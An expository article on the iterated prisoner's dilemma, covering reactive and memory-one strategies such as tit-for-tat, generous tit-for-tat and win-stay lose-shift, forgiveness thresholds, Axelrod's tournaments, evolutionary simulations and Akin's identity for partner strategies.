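# Reactive and memory-one strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: what they sustain and how learning players invade them

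## What is a strategy with one round of memory?

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which the same two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Economists and biologists use it as their standard model of reciprocity, in which one party helps another because the other has helped before or may help later. They have applied it to collusion between firms, arms races and food-sharing among animals. The game goes back to the early 1950s, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to play several rounds of a small game in which, according to theory, players should defect. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that the players seemed to grow more cooperative over time. The mathematician John Nash objected that Flood and Dresher had tested a repeated game, which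 differs from a single-round one.

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. Most such rules are very complicated. The strategies considered here depend only on the previous round, so they are simple enough to analyse exactly, and they still include most of the famous strategies.

### One round and many rounds

In a single round, two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. If only one player defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T beats R and P beats S, so two players who reason this way each get P when they could have had R. For repeated play, most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players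 cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, illustrate their results with the conventional values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Much of the literature uses a special case, the donation game. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, with b > c > 0. Defecting changes neither payoff.

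| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Defect | T = b | P = 0 |

The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c alone now describes how attractive cooperation is. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0. Some papers fix b = 1 and report only c, so their c = 0.2 means a ratio of five. The condition on taking turns always holds, because T + S equals b − c. The donation game is also additive, in the terminology of *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026). This means that a player's average payoff is b times the rate at which the other player cooperates, minus c times the player's own rate. It doesn't depend on how often the two cooperate in the same round, which shortens many calculations.

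Repeating the game is not enough to sustain cooperation if the players know when it will end. Suppose both know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. Defection is the best choice in the last round, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so defection is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Modellers therefore make the end uncertain by assuming that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or 200 when δ is 0.995. The same mathematics describes an endless game in which players weight each round's payoff by δ relative to the round before.

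When two players both use tit-for-tat (TFT), cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, each earns R in every round. A player who switches to unconditional defection (ALLD) earns T once and P from then on, for an average of (1 − δ)T + δP. In the donation game this average is (1 − δ)b, which is less than the b − c from mutual cooperation exactly when δ > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, switching therefore lowers the player's average payoff if the chance of another round is greater than 1/3.

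Most of the theory of short-memory strategies uses the limit as δ approaches 1. In that limit, only the long-run average payoff per round counts, so the opening move matters only if it affects later play.

### Strategies as lists of probabilities

A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move. It consists of two numbers (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. In a finite game, a third number gives the probability of cooperating in the first round. The difference r = p − q is the degree of reciprocity, which is 1 for TFT and 0 for a strategy that ignores the other player.

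A memory-one strategy depends on both players' last moves. It has four probabilities (p1, p2, p3, p4) of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Every reactive strategy is a memory-one strategy of the form (p, q, p, q).

| Strategy | Reactive form | Memory-one vector | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always cooperate |
| ALLD | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Always defect |
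| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the other's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, q) | (1, q, 1, q) | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability q |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | none | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat the last move after R or T, change it after P or S |

The maximum q that GTFT can have before defectors profit from it depends on b/c. WSLS cannot be written as a reactive strategy because, after the co-player cooperates, a WSLS player repeats its own previous move, whether that was cooperation or defection.

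If each probability must be 0 or 1, there are four reactive strategies and sixteen memory-one strategies. If intermediate values are allowed, the reactive strategies form a square and the memory-one strategies form a four-dimensional cube. Nowak and Sigmund (1988) pointed out in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that intermediate values can be interpreted in two ways. A player with p = 0.95 may be randomising on purpose, or may always intend to return cooperation and fail one time in twenty. Later models often represent deliberate randomising and error separately. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), a player who intends to cooperate with probability p makes the wrong move with probability ε, and so actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

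There are both empirical and mathematical reasons to focus on strategies that remember only one round. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered their partners' past decisions poorly, and others in which rules based on the last interaction described most subjects' play well. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against a given memory-one opponent in the endlessly repeated game, because whatever the long-memory player does, some memory-one strategy would have produced the same scores. Their proof covers only a single pairing, so it doesn't establish what a long memory is worth to a player who meets many kinds of opponent and must first find out which kind each one is.

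### From strategies to payoffs

When two memory-one players meet, the outcome of one round fixes the probabilities for the next, and nothing earlier matters. The game is therefore a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, with the four states CC, CD, DC and DD. Let the first player use (p1, p2, p3, p4) and the second (q1, q2, q3, q4). Each writes their own move first, so a round that is CD for the first player is DC for the second, who responds to it with q3. The players choose independently, so their probabilities multiply. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, sets out the resulting transition matrix M in this form:

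| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1·q1 | p1(1 − q1) | (1 − p1)q1 | (1 − p1)(1 − q1) |
| CD | p2·q3 | p2(1 − q3) | (1 − p2)q3 | (1 − p2)(1 − q3) |
| DC | p3·q2 | p3(1 − q2) | (1 − p3)q2 | (1 − p3)(1 − q2) |
| DD | p4·q4 | p4(1 − q4) | (1 − p4)q4 | (1 − p4)(1 − q4) |

In the long run the pair spends a fixed share of rounds in each state. These shares form the stationary distribution v, the set of four numbers that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged: vM = v, with the four adding up to 1. The first player's payoff is the average of the four possible payoffs, weighted by these shares:

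π = v(CC)·R + v(CD)·S + v(DC)·T + v(DD)·P.

For the second player S and T change places.

If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the first moves do not affect the long-run payoffs. This can fail when some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. The standard example is two TFT players who make no errors, because their payoffs depend on how they start. If they start with CC they always cooperate, if they start with DD they always defect, and if they start with CD they swap roles every round and average (T + S)/2 each.

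A small error rate removes the ambiguity, and the result is bad for TFT. Suppose that each player makes the wrong move with probability ε, so that p = 1 − ε and q = ε. Let x be the long-run rate at which each cooperates. A player cooperates either in response to cooperation or in response to defection, which gives

x = p·x + q(1 − x), and therefore x = q/(1 − p + q) = ε/(2ε) = 1/2.

Cooperation falls to one half whether the error rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gives the full distribution, which is one quarter in each of the four states for any error rate ε above zero. Each player earns (b − c)/2, half the payoff from steady cooperation.

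A first mistake turns CC into CD. Each player then copies the other's last move, which produces DC, CD, DC and so on. Only another mistake ends the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to DD as to CC. Play also stays at DD until someone makes a mistake. Since mistakes cause both the breakdowns and the repairs, making them rarer slows both equally.

ε affects only how long this takes. The gap between the current cooperation rate and one half is multiplied by p − q = 1 − 2ε each round, so it halves about every 34 rounds at ε = 0.01 and about every 3,500 at ε = 0.0001. Players who expect to meet 200 times would hardly notice the lower error rate, and the long-run figure of one half holds only in the limit of an endless game. If both players forgive a third of defections and err once in a hundred moves, the same formula gives a much higher long-run cooperation rate, about 97 per cent.

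### Equilibria, mutants and drift

A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium (strictly, a symmetric one) if it is a best response to itself, so that no player gains by departing from it alone. A deviating player could use any rule, but at least one of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies is always a best response to a memory-one strategy, so only those sixteen need checking. For reactive strategies in the donation game, Lesigang and colleagues explain that it is enough to compare the strategy's payoff against itself with what ALLC and ALLD would earn against it.

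Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round, but the repeated game has many. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least P. These equilibria include permanent cooperation, permanent defection, and many arrangements that favor one player. Showing that cooperation can be an equilibrium therefore does not establish which equilibria players reach and keep.

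Evolutionary game theory studies a population of N players, each with a strategy. The strategy that everyone uses is called the resident, and a new strategy introduced by a single player is called the mutant. Players interact, collect payoffs and occasionally compare their payoffs with someone else's. In the usual model of imitation, a player copies a role model with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the player's own and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, this probability is 1/2 regardless of payoffs. At large β, players almost always copy role models with higher payoffs and almost never copy those with lower payoffs.

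Many studies assume that mutations are rare, so that a mutant has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. (Not all do: Nowak also simulates populations in which mutants arrive often.) The chance that the mutant takes over is its fixation probability,

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π exp(−β(πmut(j) − πres(j)))),

where πmut(j) and πres(j) are the average payoffs of mutants and residents when there are j mutants. The product runs over j from 1 to i, and the sum over i from 1 to N − 1. If the two strategies always earn the same, every exponential equals 1, the denominator adds up to N, and ρ = 1/N. This neutral value is the yardstick for invasion, and a resident that holds every possible mutant to it or below is evolutionarily robust.

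A mutant can be more likely to take over than a neutral one even if it has no advantage at first. Baek and colleagues calculated that a single TFT player in a population of 100 defectors has a fixation probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. In their model, successful players leave more offspring instead of attracting more imitators. A lone TFT player earns no more than the defectors, but the strategy becomes advantageous once chance has produced a second copy, because the two can cooperate with each other.

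Chance can also undo cooperation. Among players who make no mistakes, TFT and ALLC both cooperate in every round and earn the same, so the share of ALLC players changes at random, a process known as neutral drift. Once that share is large enough, an ALLD mutant has plenty of players to exploit. Nowak and Sigmund credit this 1984 argument to Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein. When players make mistakes, TFT players earn only (b − c)/2 from one another, while an ALLC player among them earns almost b − c, so selection itself favours the players whom ALLD exploits most easily.

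## How forgiving can a player be and still sustain cooperation?

A player must forgive some defections to recover from mistakes, but can't deter defection by forgiving all of them. In the donation game, the exact limit on the share forgiven is 1 − c/b. If a reactive player always returns cooperation and forgives a smaller share of defections than this, opponents earn most by cooperating in every round.

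### The c/b threshold

Suppose that an opponent of any kind faces a reactive player (p, q) in an endless game, and cooperates in a share x of the rounds. The reactive player cooperates with probability p after each of these rounds and with probability q after the others. Its own long-run cooperation rate is therefore

px + q(1 − x) = q + rx, where r = p − q.

The opponent's average payoff is then

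b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

The opponent cannot change bq. The rest of the opponent's payoff rises with x if r is greater than c/b and falls with x if r is smaller, so the best reply is to cooperate always in the first case and to defect always in the second. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), which studies players who adjust their strategies in small steps and sometimes arrive at GTFT, explains the threshold by comparing two effects of one more unit of cooperation. It lowers the opponent's payoff by c, and it raises the other player's cooperation by r, which adds br to the opponent's payoff.

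This derivation does not depend on how the opponent decides when to cooperate, so the result holds against opponents with any amount of memory. The return comes one round later, so if the game continues after each round only with probability δ, the condition becomes δr > c/b. For TFT, which has r = 1, this is the condition δ > c/b from the previous section.

When p = 1, r = 1 − q, which exceeds c/b if q is below 1 − c/b. No opponent can then earn more than b − c, which it gets by always cooperating. Two players who both use (1, q) cooperate in every round, so the strategy is a best response to itself. A strategy with p below 1 can also have r above c/b, but the best reply to it is to cooperate more often than it does, so it is not a best response to itself.

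The maximum forgiveness, q*, rises quickly with the benefit-to-cost ratio. The last column of the table shows how well an unconditional defector does against a player who forgives one defection in three.

| b/c | Reciprocity needed (c/b) | Maximum forgiveness (q*) | ALLD's payoff against q = 1/3, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 50% |
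| 10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 37% |

For other prisoner's dilemmas, Hilbe and colleagues give the general formula

q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each of the two bounds rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. An opponent that always defects earns an average of qT + (1 − q)P per round, which is less than R when q is below (R − P)/(T − P). An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperating earns T in the first round and an average of qR + (1 − q)S in the second. The total is less than 2R when q is below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

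In the donation game, both bounds equal 1 − c/b. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/2 and 1/3, so q* is 1/3. Against a player with q = 0.4, steady cooperation earns 3 per round and constant defection earns 2.6, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns 3.1.

At r = c/b, the term with x disappears and the opponent earns bq whatever it does. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses c but raises its chance of receiving b by c/b, which gains it c on average. If p = 1, the opponent's payoff is always b − c, but the reactive player can earn less. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 2/3, an unconditional defector earns 2 per round while the reactive player loses 2/3. This is why Hilbe and colleagues require q to be strictly below q* for a partner strategy, which must never let an opponent earn R while its own user earns less.

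### What forgiveness repairs and what it costs

If nobody makes mistakes, two players who always return cooperation never have anything to forgive, and TFT does as well as GTFT. But Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low error rates drastically worsen TFT's performance. Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without risking exploitation.

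The size of the repair follows from the formulas above. Suppose that both players intend to use (1, q) and make the wrong move with probability ε. Their actual p is 1 − ε, and errors reduce their degree of reciprocity to (1 − 2ε)(1 − q). The share of their moves that are defections is then

(1 − p)/(1 − r) = ε/(q + 2ε(1 − q)),

or roughly ε/q when errors are much rarer than forgiveness. A mistaken defection provokes a retaliation with probability 1 − q, which provokes another with the same probability, and so on. On average the whole run contains 1/q defections, so a mistake leads to about ten defections if q is 0.1 and about three if q is 1/3.

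The table below compares this benefit with two drawbacks, for b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperation rates assume that players err once in a hundred moves, and the other columns ignore errors. The last column gives the share of a large population that must use the forgiving strategy before it earns more than ALLD, assuming everyone else uses ALLD. This share is cq/((b − c)(1 − q)).

| q | Cooperation rate with its own kind | ALLD's payoff against it | Share needed to out-earn ALLD |
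|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 50.0% | 0 | any |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 0.3 | 6% |
| 1/3 | 97.1% | 1 | 25% |
| 2/3 (q*) | 98.5% | 2 | cannot |
| 1 (ALLC) | 99.0% | 3 | cannot |

Most of the gain in cooperation comes from a small amount of forgiveness. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases cooperation by more than 40 percentage points, while raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 adds less than 1.5 points and doubles a defector's payoff. A group that could choose its level of forgiveness together would therefore have good reason to stay well below q*.

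Selection among individuals goes further. Let s be the rate at which residents (p, q) cooperate with one another, and x the rate at which a rare mutant cooperates with them. By the payoff formula, the mutant earns (br − c)(x − s) more than the residents. If r exceeds c/b, any mutant that cooperates more than the residents therefore earns more than they do. Residents with p = 1 cooperate in every round if there are no errors, so no mutant can cooperate more. When there are errors, a slightly more forgiving mutant cooperates slightly more often and earns slightly more. Selection therefore raises q until r falls to c/b, where cooperating more no longer increases a mutant's payoff.

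Errors also lower the threshold, to 1 − c/(b(1 − 2ε)). The effect is small when errors are rare. At b/c = 3, an error rate of 1% lowers the threshold from 0.667 to 0.660. At b/c = 1.5, however, even TFT can't make cooperation worthwhile if players err in more than one move in six.

### Axelrod's tournaments

TFT became famous through games without errors. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and he later based *The evolution of cooperation* (1984) on the results. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest average score won. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and also won the second, in which 63 strategies took part.

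TFT won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a direct match. Axelrod credited its success to properties that included never defecting first, retaliating at once, and returning to cooperation as soon as the other player did. Hilbe and colleagues point out that the result also depended on which programs entered and how Axelrod determined the winner. A more forgiving program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it.

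Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, although many of the programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, tested how much luck affected the results. They made the strategies' original Fortran code run on modern software without rewriting the strategies. Axelrod had used the same five match lengths for every pair but listed only four, so they worked out the fifth from the average he reported. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times.

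TFT again came first, with a mean score of 2.878 per round, and won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen averaged 2.861 and won 31 per cent, so Borufsen might well have won in 1980 with different random numbers. Most other entries moved by three places or fewer. Danny Champion's program fell furthest, from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in its code but couldn't establish whether the bug had affected the original result.

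The field suited TFT. Players cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves on average, and many entrants, who knew the result of the first tournament, had designed their programs to do well with TFT. Knight and colleagues added to this field every set of one, two, three or four strategies from a library of 209 others. TFT still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the resulting tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added.

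GTFT lost first place when the entrants of a 2012 tournament, several of which were more generous, were added instead. The winner was another generous memory-one strategy, with 2.834. Borufsen's program came second, and a GTFT player with q = 0.33 came third with 2.819, ahead of TFT with 2.812. These gaps are small, and in a field without errors GTFT's forgiveness could help it only against opponents that defected deliberately.

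Errors hurt TFT much more. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original field a one per cent chance of being wrong, average cooperation fell to 65 per cent and TFT lost its lead. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TFT. In a larger tournament of 272 strategies, TFT came 70th with one per cent noise and 69th with five per cent. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have added error correction if the rules had included errors.

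Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) found that TFT performed rather poorly in a noisy tournament, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners were quite effective. In the later noisy version of Axelrod's tournament, however, the winner cooperated in only 61 per cent of its moves, compared with 70 per cent for TFT. The results probably differ because the mix of opponents did. Forgiveness raises a player's payoff when the opponent defected by mistake and lowers it when the opponent defected on purpose, but a reactive player responds to both kinds of defection in the same way.

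Borufsen's program normally played much like TFT, but it had extra rules for escaping from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checked how often the opponent had cooperated, and it switched to defection if the opponent seemed to be choosing at random or defecting most of the time.

### From defection to generosity

In a tournament, the weakest programs count as much in the final average as the strongest. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund instead let successful strategies become more common. They started with 100 reactive strategies spread evenly over the square of possible values of p and q. The strategies all played endless games against one another with some error, so the population contained only approximations of TFT and ALLD. In each generation, a strategy's share of the population grew or shrank according to its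 average payoff.

Most of Nowak and Sigmund's populations ended up close to ALLD. The outcome was different if the initial strategies included TFT or one very near it. Defectors took over at first, and the reciprocating strategies almost disappeared. But once the defectors had eliminated the players they could exploit, they played mostly each other, and the few remaining TFT players did better. TFT spread and drove out the defectors. The strategy nearest to GTFT with q = 1/3 then replaced TFT.

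*Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) repeated the simulation with 121 strategies spaced about a tenth apart. Over 12,000 generations, the same sequence appeared in more detail. Near-TFT, at (0.99, 0.01), had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250. Populations then moved to q = 0.1, then to 0.2 and finally to 0.3, where they stayed. Both simulations used the conventional payoffs, for which q* is 1/3, so the next step on Grim's grid, 0.4, would have been too forgiving.

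The c/b threshold explains the order of events. Among strategies spread evenly over the square, the average degree of reciprocity is zero, which is below the threshold, so defectors score higher. GTFT can't reverse this from a small minority because its users keep losing payoff by cooperating with defectors, while TFT players lose almost nothing to them. Once TFT is common, the degree of reciprocity is close to 1, and each more forgiving strategy has an advantage over the one before until q reaches its limit.

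Several features of the model helped GTFT win. A strategy's share of the population could become arbitrarily small without reaching zero, and in Grim's rerun the eventual winner fell to less than a trillionth of its initial share before it recovered. Grim calculated that a real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for even one player using that strategy to survive. The errors were also essential. Grim argues that if the population had included a TFT player who never made mistakes, more forgiving strategies would have gained no advantage over it and TFT would have remained in place.

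The threshold also depends on everyone being equally likely to meet everyone else. Patrick Grim put the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful one. The strategy that did best forgave defections with probability 2/3, twice the value of q* for these payoffs. On a grid, forgiving players can form clusters and meet mostly one another, while successful defectors soon have other defectors as neighbours.

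Nowak and Sigmund's populations stopped changing at GTFT partly because no new strategies could appear. Wolfe and Plotkin report that when Imhof and Nowak added mutation, TFT again allowed cooperation to emerge, but the population then cycled indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative periods. GTFT is vulnerable because selection favours more forgiveness up to the threshold. There, defectors earn as much as everyone else, so a small chance increase in q can give defectors the advantage again.

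## What does remembering one's own last move add?

A reactive player cooperates with the same probability q after CD, when the other player exploited it, and after DD, when both defected. A memory-one player can respond differently to these two cases. It can also keep defecting after DC, when it exploited the other player. Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) does both. It repairs mistakes about as well as GTFT and resists the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines GTFT populations.

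### Win-stay lose-shift, move by move

A WSLS player counts R and T as wins and P and S as losses, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. The table shows a WSLS player against three opponents, with the WSLS player's move listed first.

| Round | Against WSLS (opponent errs in round 2) | Against ALLC (WSLS player errs in round 2) | Against ALLD (no errors) |
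|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CD |
| 2 | CD | DC | DD |
| 3 | DD | DC | CD |
| 4 | CC | DC | DD |
| 5 | CC | DC | CD |

When one of two WSLS players defects by mistake, the other receives S and switches to defection, while the player who erred receives T and keeps defecting. Both then receive P and return to cooperation. Including the mistake, this makes three defections, the same as the average for two GTFT players with q = 1/3. If players err once in a hundred moves, the long-run cooperation rate is about 97 per cent for both strategies.

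Against ALLC, a WSLS player who defects by mistake receives T and so keeps defecting. A mistake by the ALLC player has the same effect, because the WSLS player receives S, switches to defection and then receives T. Only another mistake ends the run of defection. Mistakes start and end these runs at the same rate, so in the long run the WSLS player defects half the time. When mistakes are rare, an ALLC mutant among WSLS players earns about b/2 − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 0.5 per round, while the residents earn about 2 from one another. Among GTFT players, the same mutant would earn at least as much as the residents. WSLS is protected against ALLC mutants only if players make mistakes, because without them WSLS and ALLC players cooperate in every round and earn the same.

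ALLD exploits WSLS in every second round. Two WSLS players resume cooperation after mutual defection, but a WSLS player also returns to cooperation against an opponent that always defects. It receives S, switches to defection, receives P and cooperates again. The defector averages b/2 per round and the WSLS player −c/2. A TFT player loses c to a defector only once.

This makes it hard for WSLS to spread among defectors. If everyone else in a large population uses ALLD, WSLS players earn more than the defectors only when their share of the population exceeds c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is one half, compared with one quarter for GTFT with q = 1/3. Some other strategy usually has to reduce the number of defectors before WSLS can spread.

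### How often WSLS prevailed

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) extended their simulations to memory-one strategies and allowed new strategies to appear. Brembs (1996) describes the design in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. Each of 40 runs began with a population using (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which amounts to tossing a coin in every round. About every 100 generations, a few players with a randomly chosen mutant strategy entered the population. Selection then worked as in Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation.

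In more than 80 per cent of the runs, a strategy close to WSLS eventually replaced the others. GTFT prevailed in some of the remaining runs. In one run, the population reached WSLS only after GTFT had failed. Defectors dominated at first, until a strategy close to TFT invaded after 92,000 generations and GTFT replaced it. More forgiving strategies then drifted in, and defectors exploited them, which began a second uncooperative period. The most common strategy in this period was close to Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), which stops cooperating after the first defection by either player. TFT invaded again, but this time a strategy close to WSLS followed it and remained until the run ended at ten million generations.

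Nowak and Sigmund attribute this success to two advantages over TFT: WSLS players correct occasional mistakes, and they exploit unconditional cooperators, who could otherwise attract defectors. However, the simulation used the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which leave exact WSLS vulnerable to ALLD. ALLD's payoff against WSLS alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as two WSLS players each earn from steady cooperation. Any errors between the WSLS players reduce their average below 3.

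The strategy that won the run described above had the vector (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946). It differed slightly from WSLS, mainly in that its probability of cooperating after mutual defection (p4) was 0.946 instead of 1. This small reduction is enough to make defection unprofitable, since an unconditional defector earns about 2.95 against this strategy, while two players who use it earn about 2.99 each.

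Exact WSLS was less durable in a second model that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1993. Brembs reports that the model's population contained the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, with a little noise in every move. When new players arrived at certain rates, the strategies' shares oscillated chaotically. Whenever TFT became common, WSLS and the forgiving strategy (1, 0, 1, 1) displaced it. The strategy (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection, then invaded them. Against WSLS it cycles through DC, DD and CC, again averaging (5 + 1 + 3)/3 = 3 with the conventional payoffs.

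In both models, WSLS can replace TFT, but the durability of WSLS seems to depend on how much an opponent can gain from repeated defection. Simulations test only the opponents that appear in them, so a general answer requires a result that covers every possible opponent.

### Akin's identity

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, obtained such results from an equation now called Akin's identity, although Akin credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The equation starts from the fact that a player who switches from cooperation to defection must switch back before making the same switch again. The numbers of switches in the two directions can therefore never differ by more than one, so over a long game the two rates are equal.

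Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, with the memory-one player's move first. This player switches from cooperation to defection with probability 1 − p1 after CC and 1 − p2 after CD. It switches from defection to cooperation with probability p3 after DC and p4 after DD. Setting the two rates equal gives

(1 − p1)v1 + (1 − p2)v2 = p3v3 + p4v4.

The formal proof uses the same idea. If x(n) is the probability that the player cooperates in round n, the left side minus the right side is the average fall in x from one round to the next. When the falls over n rounds are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last. That difference is at most 1, so the average approaches zero as n grows.

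The opponent's strategy does not appear in the equation. It affects how often each outcome occurs, but no opponent, whatever its memory, can produce shares that violate the identity. For three deterministic strategies, the constraint is especially simple:

- For TFT, v2 = v3. The two players exploit each other equally often, so they receive the same average payoff.
- For Grim, v2 = 0. An opponent can exploit a Grim player once, which has no effect on the long-run average.
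- For WSLS, v2 = v4. An opponent receives T exactly as often as both players receive P.

An opponent can average more than R against WSLS only if T + P is greater than 2R, which in the donation game means that b is less than 2c. This follows from the last constraint, because each round in which the opponent receives T must be matched by one in which it receives P. Each such pair averages (T + P)/2, and all other rounds give the opponent R or S.

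### Partner strategies

A partner strategy cooperates fully with copies of itself and never lets an opponent earn more than R. If an opponent earns R, the partner earns R too. An opponent can therefore get the highest available payoff only through mutual cooperation.

The identity makes it possible to find every memory-one partner in the donation game without discounting. Such a strategy must have p1 = 1, since otherwise two players who used it would not keep cooperating. Let π be the opponent's average payoff. Compared with steady cooperation, the opponent gains c in each CD round, loses b in each DC round and loses b − c in each DD round:

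π − (b − c) = c·v2 − b·v3 − (b − c)v4.

With p1 = 1, the identity becomes (1 − p2)v2 = p3v3 + p4v4. Multiplying the payoff equation by 1 − p2 and substituting for v2 gives

(1 − p2)(π − (b − c)) = [c·p3 − b(1 − p2)]v3 + [c·p4 − (b − c)(1 − p2)]v4.

If both brackets are negative, the opponent can reach b − c only when v3 and v4 are zero. The identity then makes v2 zero as well, so both players cooperate in essentially every round. The conditions for a partner are therefore

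p1 = 1, c·p4 < (b − c)(1 − p2) and c·p3 < b(1 − p2).

The first inequality ensures that an opponent who always defects earns less than one who cooperates. The second ensures the same for an opponent using (0, 1, 1, 1), which defects after mutual cooperation and then cooperates until mutual cooperation returns. If neither of these opponents can earn R, no opponent can earn R without cooperating fully.

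If one or both inequalities become equalities and neither is violated, two users of the strategy are still in a Nash equilibrium, except in the trivial case of a player who always repeats its own last move. But the strategy is no longer a partner, because some opponent can earn R while leaving it with less. WSLS is an example under the conventional payoffs, since ALLD earns 3 against it while the WSLS player earns only 0.5.

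Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, extended the characterisation to games with discounting. The strategy must then cooperate in the first round, p1 must equal 1, and

(T − R)(1 − δ + δp4) < δ(R − P)(1 − p2),

(T − R)(1 − δ + δp3) < δ(R − S)(1 − p2).

These formulas hold for any prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S. The extra terms appear because a player gains from the first defection immediately, while the retaliation comes later and counts for less. The table applies the conditions to the donation game. Its last column comes from separate calculations in which players err once in a hundred moves.

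| Strategy | Partner without discounting if | Partner with discounting if | Cooperation rate with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, (1, 0, 1, 0) | b > c | δ > c/b | 50% |
| Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0) | b > c | δ > c/b | 1.5% |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | b > 1.5c | δ > 1.5c/b | 97.1% |
| WSLS, (1, 0, 0, 1) | b > 2c | δ > c/(b − c) | 97.1% |

For GTFT with any q, both inequalities reduce to the reactive threshold q < 1 − c/b. TFT satisfies both in every donation game, since p4 = 0 reduces the first to 0 < b − c and the second is c < b. For WSLS, the first inequality is c < b − c. A WSLS player punishes a defection with only one round of mutual defection before cooperating again. A defector therefore gains c in one round and loses b − c in the next, so the punishment deters defection only if b is greater than 2c.

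Grim is the most effective deterrent. Hilbe and colleagues proved that if a game has any memory-one partner, Grim is one, because it sets p2, p3 and p4 to zero, which makes both inequalities as easy as possible to satisfy. But two Grim players almost never recover from a mistake. The definition of a partner assumes play without errors, so it doesn't distinguish partners that keep cooperating when errors occur from those that don't.

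A memory-one player can also deter defection more strongly than WSLS by recovering more slowly. The strategy (1, 0, 0, p4), which cooperates with probability p4 after mutual defection, is a partner if p4 is less than (b − c)/c. When b = 1.5c, WSLS is not a partner, but this strategy is if p4 is below one half. Recovery takes longer because both players must choose to cooperate in the same round.

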